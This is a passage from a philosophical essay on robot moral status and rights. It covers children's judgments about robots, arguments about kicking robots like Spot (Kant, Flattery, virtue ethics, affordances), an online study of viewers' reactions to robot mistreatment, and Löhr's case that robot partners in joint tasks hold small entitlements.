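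Younger children sometimes make a related distinction between rules and moral standing. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, preschoolers judged humans and robots similarly on whether they had followed a conventional rule. When asked about rescue, they thought it more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot, but did not favor the human when both had behaved well. The contrast between rules and rescue was not statistically reliable, and the researchers didn't measure whether the children thought robots could suffer. Rescue questions are still useful because they set one being's claim against another's. The Robovie interview included no such question, which is one reason it reveals so little about how much weight children give a robot's claims.

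### Graded rights or discomfort

The children in the Robovie study may simply have been upset. They had played with a friendly robot, heard it plead and watched an adult shut it away. Most of the protections they supported concerned things they had just seen happen, whereas they were only asked about ownership, wages and voting. Discomfort about the scene could therefore explain why they supported some rights and not others, even if they had no considered view about which rights a robot has.

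The alien questions count against this explanation, because most of the children objected both to crushing a robot and to putting one in a warehouse, and they hadn't seen anyone do either. Discomfort alone also wouldn't lead a child to say that putting Robovie in the closet would be wrong in a country where everyone did it. And some children defended Robovie without finding it especially lifelike. Eight of the 90 scored high on the moral questions and moderate to low on the questions about its mind and its value as a companion. But only 31% met all three conditions for the closet, so for many of the 54% who called it wrong, there is no good evidence of anything more definite than unease.

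A related objection is that children who talk this way about robots are pretending. Kahn and colleagues attribute a version of it to the psychologist Herbert Clark, who compares robots to characters in a play. An audience cares about King Lear without believing that the actor has lost a kingdom. Kahn and colleagues reply that the children kept to their views through a long interview that sometimes challenged them. They also cite Severson's study of the robot dinosaur, in which she asked children directly whether they had to pretend that the robot could feel. They report that the question revealed pretence about a stuffed animal but not about the robot. Shen, however, reports that the amount of pretence didn't differ significantly between the robot and the other things, including the stuffed animal, and that Severson concluded her method probably hadn't triggered pretence about any of them.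 If Shen is right, the study still suggests that children meant what they said in the interview, but it is weaker evidence about whether they were pretending when they hugged the robot.

The hidden remote operation is a separate problem, because the children may have been sincere but judging an autonomous robot that didn't exist. Robovie's fear was scripted, and so were the two moral complaints, unfairness and hurt feelings, that the interviewer later asked about. Across all three age groups, the answer most favourable to Robovie, at 88%, was agreement with Robovie's own words when the interviewer repeated them. Shen's results show that the effect doesn't depend on hidden operators, since most of the younger children defended a toy that they had watched fail. But Momo's complaint about its memory was also scripted. It would be useful to know how children judge the same blow when the robot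 says nothing.

How a study scores answers can change the results as much as the robot does. In an earlier study that Shen discusses, 90% of eight- and nine-year-olds judged it a moral violation to insult a character on a screen, but they didn't have to give a moral reason. Shen's own study required one, and 47% of the same age group met the conditions for the character on the phone. Shen's study asked about a blow rather than an insult, so scoring probably isn't the whole explanation, but comparing the two percentages as measures of sympathy for virtual characters would be seriously misleading.

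There is fair evidence that many children, especially younger ones, think some duties are owed to a robot. The evidence for adults is much thinner, because the large surveys mostly recorded which rights people favoured, not whom they thought the duties were owed to. Nobody has shown that either group thinks in terms of hard and soft rights. To find out, researchers would have to ask, for example, what could justify breaking a promise to a robot, and whether someone who broke it without a good reason should apologise, pay or face no consequences.

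Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle what people owe robots, as the Robovie interview shows. When the interviewer asked about a country where people put robots in closets all the time, 47% of the children said it would still be wrong there. These children didn't think general acceptance made the practice right, and by the same reasoning, general disapproval in Seattle wouldn't make it wrong. Their judgments also rested partly on beliefs about Robovie's mind. If those beliefs were false, the judgments lose much of their support, no matter how many children shared them.

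Acceptance may matter more for soft rights, which rely on a practice of criticism. If nobody in a nursing home would reproach a colleague for switching off the robot without warning, the home has no such practice. But staff could equally reproach each other for the sake of the residents or the owner, so the practice wouldn't show that they owe the robot anything.

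## A robot that is kicked

In 2015 the company Boston Dynamics published a video of Spot, a robot that walks on four legs like a dog. In the video, an employee kicks Spot hard, and it staggers sideways but stays up. The company wanted to show how agile the robot was, but many viewers felt sorry for it. *I saw it on YouTube* (Küster et al.) quotes one who told Boston Dynamics to stop kicking "those poor robots". PETA, an animal-rights organisation, commented that it wouldn't lose sleep over the incident and that kicking a robot was far better than kicking a real dog. It added that "most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate".

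If the kick was wrong, whom did it wrong? The grandson who cracked the nursing-home robot's joint wronged the rental company, but Boston Dynamics was kicking its own robot. Hardly anyone thinks Spot could feel the kick. The viewers were upset because the kick seemed wrong, so their distress can't be what made it wrong. If it were, the same kick would have been fine without a camera. Mamak, who worries about the public's discomfort at violence against robots, comes close to accepting that conclusion, since he thinks the law should not ban such violence in private. The kick may still have wronged the employee himself or the people he might treat badly later.

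### Kant's dog

Immanuel Kant discussed the similar case of a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work. Kant granted that dogs can feel, but he held that people owe them nothing directly, because he thought only rationally autonomous beings had moral status. In his view, the man still damages his own humanity, because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

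Several writers on technology have extended this reasoning to robots. The philosopher Tobias Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, gives the most careful version. It concerns "sentient-like" robots, which look and behave as if they could feel:

1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that would make them more likely to treat humans badly.
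3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

The argument assumes that robots can't feel and that nothing has moral status without feeling. People who accept DeGrazia's account of moral status and think that no present robot meets it can therefore use the argument. Flattery uses "badly" to mean in ways that would be wrong if the robot had moral status, so the first premise doesn't assume that anyone has wronged the robot.

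The word "regularly" also limits the premise to habits, so the premise barely applies to an employee who kicks Spot once for a video. It applies better to someone who shoves robots every working day, or to a child who kicks the same robot whenever it passes.

Flattery assumes the second premise without much defence, as a duty that other reasons can outweigh. The duty has to be of that kind, because few people would ban having more than a couple of drinks or doing stressful jobs such as policing, though both probably make people more likely to treat others badly. Anderson, another defender of the argument, wants ethical laws to require respect for robots "if there is any chance" that people would otherwise treat each other worse. Applied to alcohol, that standard would require closing every bar.

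In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2015), the robotics researcher Kate Darling makes the best-known case for turning this sort of duty into law. She observes that most discussions of robot rights imagine androids indistinguishable from people, as in the film *Blade Runner*. In the novel the film is based on, the main character falls in love with an android that he knows is only pretending to love him back. Darling suggests that people's moral consideration of robots may similarly depend more on their own feelings than on anything inside the machine. Engineers design toasters to make toast and social robots to engage people socially, and she thinks this difference may at some point justify treating them differently in law. Elsewhere she gives Kant's reason, that people who treat non-humans inhumanely become inhumane themselves, and says that this "logically extends to the treatment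 of robotic companions".

A law with Kant's rationale would go further than property law, which forbids people to smash a neighbour's car but lets them smash their own. As Flattery points out, such a law would stop people from smashing their own lifelike robots, much as animal-cruelty law applies to a dog's owner. Boston Dynamics couldn't defend kicking Spot by saying that it owned the robot, and would presumably need an exemption for testing.

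### Whether the habit carries over

Kant's argument is about how people get used to responding to signs of pain, and a robot can show those signs. He didn't think that a dog's suffering gave anyone a duty to it, so the objection that dogs suffer and robots don't is weak against his argument in particular.

Paula Sweeney has a better version of the objection. People believe that a yelping dog is in pain but that a yelping robot is not. If habits depend on beliefs like these, somebody could spend years smashing robots without becoming more willing to hurt a creature she believes can feel.

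Flattery replies that moral reactions depend more on how a thing behaves than on what people believe about it. There is a fair amount of evidence for this. Bartneck and his collaborators found that people were more reluctant to strike or switch off robots that simulated intelligence and emotion. In another study, people watching videos of harsh treatment showed more empathy for robots with human features than for those without. Soldiers have wanted their own damaged robots repaired and returned rather than replaced. In a workshop, Darling had groups play with Pleo, the robot dinosaur, for about 45 minutes, then told them to punish it and finally to destroy it. According to Flattery, all the participants refused to destroy their Pleos, although they believed the robots couldn't feel.

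This supports about half of what the first premise requires. People can clearly feel bad about mistreating something they know can't be hurt. But the premise also requires that overriding this feeling weakens it, and that this makes them treat people worse. Darling's workshop provides no evidence about either, because the participants didn't override the feeling. Surgeons override a similar feeling when they cut into patients, and getting used to this doesn't seem to make them violent at home.

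Flattery knows of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans. The nearest evidence comes from research on video games and animal cruelty. In a 2020 resolution, the American Psychological Association reported that playing violent games was associated with more aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and less empathy. Other research finds no such link, and nobody has conclusively connected the games to real violence. Flattery thinks the lack of conclusive evidence should not reassure anyone much, because no ethics board would approve an experiment that gave players a chance to assault somebody. He also expects a robot to affect people more than a character on a screen does, because the robot is physically present.

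He considers animal cruelty a closer comparison. There is considerable evidence that people who are violent to animals tend to be violent to humans too, but it doesn't show that one causes the other, because someone who lacks empathy may do both. Flattery answers that abusing animals probably strengthens the underlying trait in such people, and that abusing robots might do the same. This is plausible, but the comparison is weakest where Sweeney challenges it, because people who torment a cat generally know that it suffers. The evidence about cats applies to robots only if that knowledge makes little difference, which is the point in dispute.

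So the first premise is a reasonable guess that nobody has tested. It may still justify asking a child to stop kicking a robot, because the child loses almost nothing by stopping, but it is a weak basis for prosecuting an adult.

### The kicker's character

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, has developed a version of the argument that relies less on predictions and more on virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express and form. On this view, kicking a robot can be wrong because it is cruel, even if nobody suffers later as a result. Robert Sparrow similarly argues that cruelty to a robot reveals something bad about a person, whether or not it affects how that person later treats people or animals.

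Coeckelbergh thinks the usual accounts of virtue concentrate too much on the individual. He borrows Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a practice, a shared activity with its own standards of excellence, within which people learn to do things well or badly, including how to behave morally. He also takes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu the idea that habits form over time and in the body. A child who kicks a robot may have picked up the habit at home, at school or at a football club, and if so, those places deserve some criticism as well as the child.

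This helps explain the kick to Spot, which was part of the practice of testing machines. Engineers push a robot to find out whether it falls over, and doing that well is a minor professional virtue. Teenagers who corner a delivery robot and kick it for the fun of watching it struggle might use the same force, but they are engaged in a different practice. The argument about consequences does not easily account for this difference, since an engineer might kick far more robots in a year than the teenagers do.

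It is hard to say what makes the teenagers cruel. Cruelty ordinarily involves enjoying someone's suffering or not caring about it, and the teenagers may know that the robot isn't suffering. If they enjoy its struggles because these look like distress, that is arguably a vice, but if they simply like kicking things that move, it might be no worse than kicking a ball. The virtue argument therefore seems to cover only some of what might be called "robot abuse".

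*Sympathy for Dolores* combines virtue ethics with a theory of social recognition. It proposes counting social robots as moral patients but denies them any rights, on the grounds that they are instruments with no intrinsic dignity. This position sounds odd if a moral patient is a being that people can wrong. A reason that comes from the kicker's character alone shows only that he should give the robot some moral consideration, which is a weaker and safer claim than that he can wrong it.

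### A duty that nobody owes to the robot

We can test whom a duty is owed to by changing the facts about everyone else. Suppose a short training course could stop any habit from carrying over from robots to people. Graduates would then have no reason under Kant's argument to spare Spot, even though the kick would do the same thing to Spot as before. If researchers discovered that kicking robots made people gentler with each other, the same argument would favor kicking robots. A duty owed to the robot wouldn't depend on how kicking it affects the way people treat each other.

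The duty not to kick the robot is indirect. It protects whoever the kicker might meet later, as the duty not to drive drunk protects whoever is on the road. Kant would add that the kicker also owes it to himself. Either way, the robot has no claim, and so no right, hard or soft. A ban on kicking lifelike robots would exist for people's sake, so it wouldn't give robots a negative right not to be attacked, however large the fine. Public disapproval of robot kickers wouldn't give robots a soft right either, if people disapproved because of what the kicking does to the kickers.

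Flattery uses the phrase "indirect rights". He uses "right" for any protection or assurance that a community gives, including a tenant's use of a parking space and a graduate's entitlement to wear doctoral robes at a ceremony. In this broad sense, a law against kicking Spot would give Spot a right.

Critics have complained that these are not real rights. Gordon says the argument's "great weakness" is that it gives the robot itself no moral claim, and Gunkel objects that protecting a robot for our sake treats it as a mere instrument. Flattery replies that the argument assumes robots have no moral status, so no one is being treated as an instrument. This is a fair defence of the argument, but it means accepting that no one owes the robot anything.

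A legislature could still write the law as a claim belonging to the robot, as it does for corporations, and the robot would then have a legal right. But Kant's argument gives no reason to prefer this to an ordinary prohibition, which would protect people equally well without requiring anyone to represent Spot in court.

### What 201 viewers felt

Two recent papers study what people feel and think when they watch someone mistreat a robot. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2025) concentrates on emotions, and *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, January 2026) on people's moral outlook. Both report 201 participants with an average age of 43.60, including 107 men and 93 women, and give the same statistics for how human the robots seemed. They are almost certainly two analyses of one experiment, so the second paper isn't independent support for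 the first.

The researchers found three videos on the internet, each about 35 seconds long. They recruited participants online and randomly assigned each to watch one of the videos. They used software to check the participants' faces, through their webcams, for brief signs of anger. The participants then rated their feelings and the robot, and answered open-ended questions about right and wrong.

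| | Spider (six legs) | Two-Foot (two legs) | Unitree (humanoid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did to it | Broke off its legs one by one | Kicked and pushed it over | Struck, shoved and taunted it |
| How human it seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Anger that viewers reported | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt that viewers reported | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions per viewer | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

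Viewers of the two robots that looked more human reported significantly more anger than viewers of the spider. For guilt, only the difference between Two-Foot and the spider was statistically significant. The effects were modest. The choice of video accounted for about 8% of the variation in reported anger and 3% in guilt.

The October paper was about the uncanny valley, the idea that people find almost-human machines repellent. Two-Foot got the highest ratings for eeriness and also produced the most angry faces, even though one might expect revulsion to reduce sympathy. Yang and colleagues conclude that uncanniness may even strengthen the urge to protect a robot, but the evidence for that is thin. Viewers rated Two-Foot and the humanoid about equally human, and Two-Foot was reliably more "spine-tingling" but not reliably eerier. The angry faces averaged fewer than one for every two viewers.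 It is safer to conclude that eeriness didn't stop people from getting angry on a robot's behalf.

Even the main result has another possible explanation, because the videos differed in more than the robots. The spider got the least sympathy, although losing its legs was arguably the worst thing that happened to any of the robots, which fits the view that appearance matters. But the January paper mentions that the people in the other two videos were laughing as they kicked and pushed, so some of the viewers' anger may have been about the laughing. To separate the effect of the laughing from that of appearance, the researchers would have needed videos of the same people doing the same thing to different robots.

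Other research casts doubt on how much a robot's shape matters. *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* (2025) analysed 1,395 stories that 465 people made up about humans treating robots morally or immorally. The storytellers showed signs of seeing the robot as a moral patient about equally often whether it resembled a person, an animal or a machine. Perhaps appearance affects how angry people get at a video more than whether they can imagine wronging a robot.

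### What the viewers thought was wrong

For the January paper, the researchers also gave participants a questionnaire about their moral values. The more a participant valued care and fairness over loyalty, authority and purity, the higher their "progressivism" score. The researchers then split the participants at the middle into 100 high scorers and 101 low scorers. High scorers were somewhat more willing to be physically close to the robot (5.97 against 5.46). The paper reports no significant difference in anger between the groups, and the type of robot affected both groups in much the same way.

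The written answers varied more. Low scorers who saw the spider mostly thought of it as property, and some were curious how many legs it could lose and still walk. Of the 68 low scorers who saw one of the other two robots, roughly 40% supported some kind of legal protection and 60% opposed it. High scorers who saw those robots often said protection should depend on future developments, such as robots becoming sentient. In both groups, many of the people who condemned the treatment said much more about the people in the video than about the robot's own claims. One low scorer asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?"

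So Kant's argument seems to come naturally to people who have probably never read him, but that doesn't show that it is true. Another viewer thought that someone who wants to treat a robot poorly would probably want to treat people poorly too. This may well be correct even if kicking robots doesn't change anyone's character. If unkind people are more likely to kick robots, the kick reveals a fault that was already there, which fits Sparrow's argument better than Kant's.

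Neither paper can show how people who kick robots later treat other people. The participants watched a short video but didn't kick a robot themselves, and the researchers didn't measure how they treated anyone afterwards. To test Kant's premise, researchers would need some people to kick a lifelike robot regularly and others to kick something like a punchbag, and then compare how the two groups treated a stranger who needed help. They would also need to follow both groups for long enough to see a habit form.

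### Building fewer robots that seem to suffer

Based on their results, Yang and colleagues suggest that designers should give human-like features to robots in public places, service jobs and schools, where people are likely to abuse them. They hope these features would make people more protective. This goes well beyond their evidence, since they measured how angry onlookers became, not whether people tempted to kick a robot would hold back. Someone who enjoys tormenting a robot might enjoy it more if it looked human.

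Flattery's argument leads to nearly the opposite advice, which he raises as a difficulty for anyone who wants to use the argument to justify robot rights. If lifelike robots put people's treatment of each other at risk, a society can manage the risk by protecting the robots or avoid most of it by making fewer of them. Kant didn't have the second option with dogs, because people don't manufacture them. Flattery thinks the second option is better by default, because it removes the danger more effectively and doesn't require a large and contentious change to the law. He therefore proposes that designers should, other things being equal, minimise the appearance of sentience in robots that people will meet.

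This differs from the more familiar demand that robots not deceive people. Margaret Boden and others have proposed that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, and a clear panel showing the circuits might satisfy them. It wouldn't satisfy Flattery, because he thinks people react to a whimpering robot even when they know what it is. His principle concerns reactions that people can't help, so it doesn't cover the robot vacuum cleaners that some owners have treated as pets, or the pet rocks of the 1970s, because people chose to treat them that way.

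Other reasons can outweigh the principle. A robot that seems to have feelings might do something important for a patient that a plainer machine could not, and a few such robots might even help people become kinder. But anyone who supports robot rights on Kantian grounds must first explain why robots should be made to seem to have feelings. It would be hard to justify a robot vacuum cleaner that cries out when it bumps into a chair.

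### Robots made for kicking

Arzu Formanek, in *Robotics Affordance Mixtures and the ‘Kickable’ Challenge to Anthropomorphism*, objects to assuming, without showing, that kicking a robot is mistreatment. Everyone in this debate so far has described it that way and then argued about whether it matters. In Formanek's view, philosophers start from a graphic scene, such as a man kicking a robot dog, and call it abuse before they ask what is wrong with it. They also neglect the ordinary things people do with robots every day.

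Her alternative relies on affordances, the actions that a thing makes possible for someone. A chair affords sitting, and also standing on to change a light bulb. Robots offer unusual combinations, which Formanek calls affordance mixtures, because people can both use them as products and interact with them socially. For example, a sparring robot in a martial-arts gym might greet trainees by name, take their kicks and tell them which ones were sloppy. The robot is there to be kicked, so a trainee who refused out of respect for it would have misunderstood its purpose, although she might sensibly say hello to it.

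Formanek (2025), in *Is It Wrong to Kick Kickable?*, argues that robot ethics therefore needs a way to distinguish "an everyday usage from an abuse". The experiment on the three videos shows how easily the two can be confused. Both papers call the treatment in all three videos abuse, but some viewers of the spider video thought its legs were being broken to test how well it could cope with damage. If they were right, that video showed an ordinary use of the robot.

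Flattery has a partial answer, since by treating a robot "badly" he means only treating it in ways that would be wrong if it had moral status. But to apply this test to Spot, we have to imagine what Spot would care about. A being with a dog's interests would mind the kick, but one with Spot's body, which can stay upright after a shove, might not mind it or might enjoy the exercise. The test gives the expected answer, that kicking Spot treats it badly, only if we assume Spot would have a dog's interests, and Formanek is challenging that assumption.

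Formanek's objection wouldn't apply to Kant's argument if the first premise didn't call kicking a robot mistreatment. The premise could instead be that people who regularly kick robots that seem to suffer become more likely to hurt humans. This is a prediction, so it needs evidence.

Her own proposal is also incomplete, because being able to do something with an object, such as smash a shop window, doesn't make it acceptable. Requiring that designers intended the use helps, but it isn't enough. A company could design a humanoid robot to beg for mercy when its owner kicks it, and sell it to customers who enjoy hearing it beg. Kicking would then be an intended use, but the virtue argument would be at its strongest against the people who bought the robot.

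### Sociomorphing and OASIS

Formanek draws on *Sociomorphing, Not Anthropomorphizing* to separate use from abuse. The paper proposes that people who treat robots socially are often sociomorphing, which means perceiving non-human social capacities that the robot really has. The usual view is that they anthropomorphise, meaning that they project imaginary human capacities onto the machine.

Suppose a delivery robot detects a pedestrian, slows down and waits until she has passed. If she nods and walks on, she is sociomorphing, and she has made no mistake, because the robot did give way to her. If she thinks the robot is shy, she is anthropomorphising. The viewers who saw panic in Spot's scrabbling legs were probably doing the same, because all Spot demonstrably did was keep its balance.

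Sociomorphing is part of a larger framework, the Ontology of Asymmetric Social Interactions (OASIS). OASIS classifies interactions in which one party lacks the capacities that human social action requires and simulates them. The philosopher Johanna Seibt (2017), in *Towards an ontology of simulated social interaction*, distinguishes five kinds of simulation: approximating, displaying, mimicking, imitating and replicating. She also rejects the view that people treat robots as fictions, a view close to what Clark suggested when he compared them to characters in a play.

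Seibt breaks each type of interaction into its component processes. A robot can carry out each process fully or simulate it in one of the five ways, which gives at least six possibilities per process. If a greeting consisted of three processes, such as noticing someone, turning to face them and being glad to see them, the robot's side could take 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 forms. It is therefore rather crude to ask whether an interaction with a robot is "really" social.

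The same analysis applies to a kick. Bullying a person usually involves somebody who wants to dominate and a victim who tries to get away and feels hurt or humiliated. When the teenagers corner the delivery robot, their wish to dominate may be real. The robot tries to get around them, in the sense that it plans a new route. It doesn't feel humiliated, and at most it displays humiliation with a sad noise. In the gym, the trainee wants to practise, the robot doesn't try to escape, and the kick is part of a lesson. The two kicks could look alike in a photograph, but we can tell the interactions apart without treating the robot as if it were a dog.

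This is a useful way to describe the cases, but two people could agree on every detail of what the teenagers and the robot did and still disagree about whether the teenagers did anything wrong. To settle that, they would need a separate moral reason, such as the owner's claim to an undamaged robot or the effect on the teenagers' character.

Sociomorphing may also affect whether Kant's first premise is true. Someone who sees a robot as a machine with a few social abilities of its own might develop habits that apply only to robots. One viewer of Two-Foot wrote, "I imagined a small child being bullied", and a person who imagined that and kept kicking would have to ignore a feeling much closer to ordinary compassion. If kicking robots makes some people harsher to each other, they are probably people who imagine a victim like this and keep kicking, so a study of the premise should ask participants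 how they see the robot.

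## A robot as a partner in a shared task

The sparring robot in the gym takes kicks and corrects the trainee, and the two have a lesson to complete together. Löhr thinks that doing something together creates rights between the partners, and that a robot could have some of these rights even if it felt nothing. These are small rights, such as having one's partner arrive on time, follow the rules of chess or not oversalt the soup.

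### Jack and Sue go for a walk

In philosophy, a joint action is one in which two or more people coordinate to bring something about, as when they paint a room or carry a sofa together. Much of the work on what partners in a joint action owe each other comes from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, and Löhr builds on her work.

Gilbert (1990), in *Walking Together*, asks what makes two people walking side by side count as walking together. In her example, Sue is walking along a road when Jack falls in beside her. Each would like the other's company, but neither knows this about the other, so they aren't yet walking together. Gilbert thinks it wouldn't be enough for each to announce the goal of continuing to walk with the other. If Jack then drew ahead, Sue might expect him to slow down, but she wouldn't be entitled to rebuke him. She becomes entitled to do so when he asks to join her and she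 agrees. From then on she can complain about his pace, and he owes it to her to do something about the gap.

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, explains the difference with what she calls a joint commitment. Two people form one when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other to some goal, and both know they have done so. Unless they have agreed otherwise, neither can cancel it alone. Because they made the commitment together, each can rebuke the other for departing from it. In Gilbert's usage, to have the standing to demand something of a partner is to have a right to it.

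On her account these are not moral rights. People who had no concept of moral duty could still go for a walk together, and they would recognise these rights. The rights hold even between partners in crime. A lookout owes it to the other burglars to stay at his post, although he ought to go home. This helps Löhr's argument, because a right that doesn't come from morality might not require its holder to have moral status.

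Researchers disagree about whether ordinary people share Gilbert's view. *Intuitions about joint commitment*, which put controlled scenarios to people with no background in the debate, found hints of a link between commitment and joint action but no evidence that commitment is essential to it. In *Response to Löhr*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar defend a more normative view of joint action, using new experiments they ran after Löhr criticised their earlier work. Löhr's argument about robots could hold either way, because it needs only the weaker claim that partners often criticise each other and are often right to, which is hard to deny.

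### Arnold, Anita and the wrong timber

Löhr usually uses a pair named Arnold and Anita as his example. He first describes them as two people and then asks what changes if Anita is a robot without consciousness. One of their projects is building a house.

Suppose Arnold and a robot, Anita, have agreed that he will arrive with the timber at eight and she will have the site ready. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes a commitment as an assurance from one party that leads the other to form an expectation, where both know this. Arnold has given an assurance, and Anita has planned the morning around it, which is at least a robot's version of an expectation.

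Arnold arrives at ten with the wrong boards. Anita, the robot, tells him that he has held up the work and that it will stop building with him if this goes on. A human partner would have said much the same, for the same purpose. Arnold can apologise and promise to check the list next time, offer an excuse, such as the yard having sold out, or dispute the criticism by showing that the list was wrong. If he shrugs and does the same thing next week, Anita looks for another human to build with. Löhr points out that Arnold may be the assistant here, since unskilled people might be cheaper than a highly skilled robot.

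Several things that Gilbert discusses for humans, and that apply easily to robots too, could cancel Anita's entitlement before Arnold breached it. Arnold could ring the night before and get Anita's agreement to start at ten. The two might have understood from the outset that he would come when he could. In Gilbert's example of such an understanding, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk together for as long as it suits them both, so neither needs the other's permission to stop. Or Arnold might be unable to come because his van has broken down, in which case he need only say so.

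It is different if Arnold is late because he stopped to help at a car crash. The need to help outweighs Anita's entitlement without cancelling it, so he still owes her an explanation.

### From criticism to entitlement

Löhr's argument that Anita really has this entitlement can be set out in steps:

1. When partners criticise, praise and apologise to each other, what makes their words correct is mainly that the words do their job, which is to help people cooperate.
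2. These words would do the same job with a robot that could respond to them properly.
3. So people who used them with such a robot would be using them correctly.
4. Criticism presupposes that somebody did what they weren't entitled to do, and praise that somebody did more than they had to.
5. So the robot and its partner have entitlements and duties towards each other.

Löhr supports the second step with a thought experiment in which the human Anita turns out to be a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. He thinks she could still demand that Arnold be on time or stop cheating at chess, and that her demands would still get him to comply. If so, replacing the zombie with a robot that behaves the same way shouldn't matter.

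This argument doesn't rely on consciousness or on Gilbert's joint commitment. Gilbert explains partners' rights by the fact that the partners expressed their readiness to be committed. Löhr doesn't claim that robots can do that. He says that a weak "proto cooperation", such as playing tennis with a robot, is enough. So he uses her examples without her explanation, and has to rely on the usefulness of criticism and praise instead. There is little doubt that they are useful. Salice and Michael (2017), in *Joint commitments and group identification in human-robot interaction*, give reasons for thinking that commitments help people plan together and stay motivated to contribute to shared goals.

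In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) doubts that robots perform joint actions. He imagines two robots lifting a piano onto a truck, each adjusting to what the other does. He calls this a "joint doing" rather than a joint action, because existing robots have no beliefs or intentions and the people who programmed them chose what the lifting was for. He also argues that robots can't have the rights and duties of institutional roles such as police officer, because many of these are moral and robots aren't moral agents.

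Löhr could accept nearly all of this, because he doesn't rely on genuine joint action or moral rights. But Miller adds that a robot succeeds or fails at a task only in the way a car's brakes do. If so, telling Anita that the soup is too salty is like telling a mechanic that the brakes are soft. You can report a fault without presupposing that anyone had a duty, so the fourth step wouldn't apply.

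### Which robots could be partners

Löhr separates criticism from a fault report by requiring a kind of robot he calls a "cooperob". It must change what it does in response to criticism and praise, and be able to assess whether a criticism is justified. It must also be able to state its own conditions for working with someone and refuse if that person doesn't meet them. If a robot is only a tool, Arnold can say "speed up" without giving a reason, and the words make it go faster. A cooperob could ask why Arnold shouldn't slow down instead.

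Löhr illustrates refusal with a household robot and a family member called John, who keeps pushing it. The robot tells him to stop if he wants any more sandwiches. When he carries on, it associates the pushing with his face and refuses his next order. It serves him again after he apologizes, but if he eats the sandwich and pushes the robot again, a second apology won't be enough.

Someone could build a fairly crude version of this with a camera and a list of faces. A cash machine that keeps a customer's card after three wrong PINs also refuses service until somebody fixes the problem, and nobody thinks the customer owes it an apology. So refusal can't be enough. The difference must be that a customer can't argue with a cash machine, which means Löhr's condition depends mostly on his requirement that the robot can assess reasons. That makes the condition more demanding than the sandwich example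 suggests.

Factory arms and driverless vehicles fail this standard, as Löhr says, and so does the simple robot that a bored hiker leaves on the mountain. Robovie seemed to meet the standard when it protested about the interrupted game, but the objection came from its human operators. Momo couldn't follow a simple question. In 2022, Löhr thought cooperobs might not exist yet but probably would in the near future.

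Language models have brought robots closer to being partners. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* describes typical exchanges in which a chatbot accepts a correction, apologises and promises to be more careful. The words are right, but a chatbot that apologised for every complaint, fair or unfair, wouldn't be assessing the complaints, and its promise would mean little if it kept no record of it. A robot with a good language model could probably argue its side about the timber. To be a partner in Löhr's sense, it would also have to keep to its conditions when Arnold coaxed it to drop them, and give way when he had a point.

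Some philosophers would ask for more than the right behaviour. Butlin and Viebahn, whom Löhr quotes, doubt that current chatbots make assertions, partly because losing credibility isn't bad for a system with no interests. A similar doubt applies to criticising a robot that can't mind being criticised. Löhr doesn't say so, but this doubt weakens the case for robots having duties more than the case for their having rights. When Anita criticises Arnold for being late, Arnold can certainly mind that he might lose a partner.

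### Useful talk and true talk

A parent may get a toddler to bed by saying that the sun has gone to bed, even though this falsely presupposes that the sun sleeps. Perhaps telling Arnold that he owes Anita an apology is a useful fiction of the same kind.

Löhr insists that robots really can have these rights, and that people don't merely have reasons to talk as if they did. He defends this with the first step of his argument, that serving its function makes this vocabulary correct. He calls that step an assumption that is "at least not implausible" and says he doesn't argue for its truth. So he has an answer to the objection, but someone who thinks talk of these rights is a fiction will reject the assumption too.

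A better reply, which Löhr does not give, is that some facts consist only in a shared practice. A bishop in chess can move diagonally because players treat it as able to, and there is nothing inside the piece for them to be wrong about. A useful and settled practice could make a partner's entitlements real if they are like the bishop's moves, but not if they are like sleep, which requires more than other people's way of talking. Gilbert's account falls in between. Partners create their rights themselves by committing their wills, and it is doubtful that a robot has a will to commit.

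The comparison with chess works well for rules about starting times and timber, but less well for apologies, which normally express regret to someone who has a grievance. Löhr understands an apology to Anita as a signal that Arnold accepts the criticism and plans to meet the robot's conditions in future. Such a signal could be useful, but a driver who re-enters a forgotten code to start a car gives a similar one without having wronged the car.

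*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) objects to the richer kind of apology. It argues that self-respect requires people not to treat beings without the relevant moral standing as they treat their equals, and that current chatbots lure or pressure users into doing so. A heartfelt apology to Anita would seem to be such treatment. Arnold can avoid the problem by meaning no more than Löhr's signal, but an apology that means less is also weaker evidence that he owed Anita anything.

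### Whose claim is it?

Anita presumably belongs to someone. When Arnold turns up two hours late, the owner loses two hours of an expensive machine's time, but that may not be the only reason to complain.

Löhr replies that the entitlements in a joint action don't reduce to the owner's. If Anita oversalts the soup, Arnold should correct Anita, because the company will only tell him that the robot is still learning. Anita and the company would also explain the mistake differently. Anita might say that the measurement was wrong or that it was going to add water later, while the company could at most have an engineer describe the algorithm. Löhr compares asking the company to asking a neuroscientist why a child spilled the milk.

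Löhr's later work on chatbots extends this reply. He accepts that Amazon's Alexa is only a go-between when someone uses it to buy chocolate, so Amazon owes the apology if socks arrive instead. But suppose a future Alexa that learns from its user fails to turn the oven on at six, and dinner is cold. The company said the device would make mistakes at first, and the device isn't defective. Löhr concludes that responsibility for this mistake is best attributed to the chatbot, not the company.

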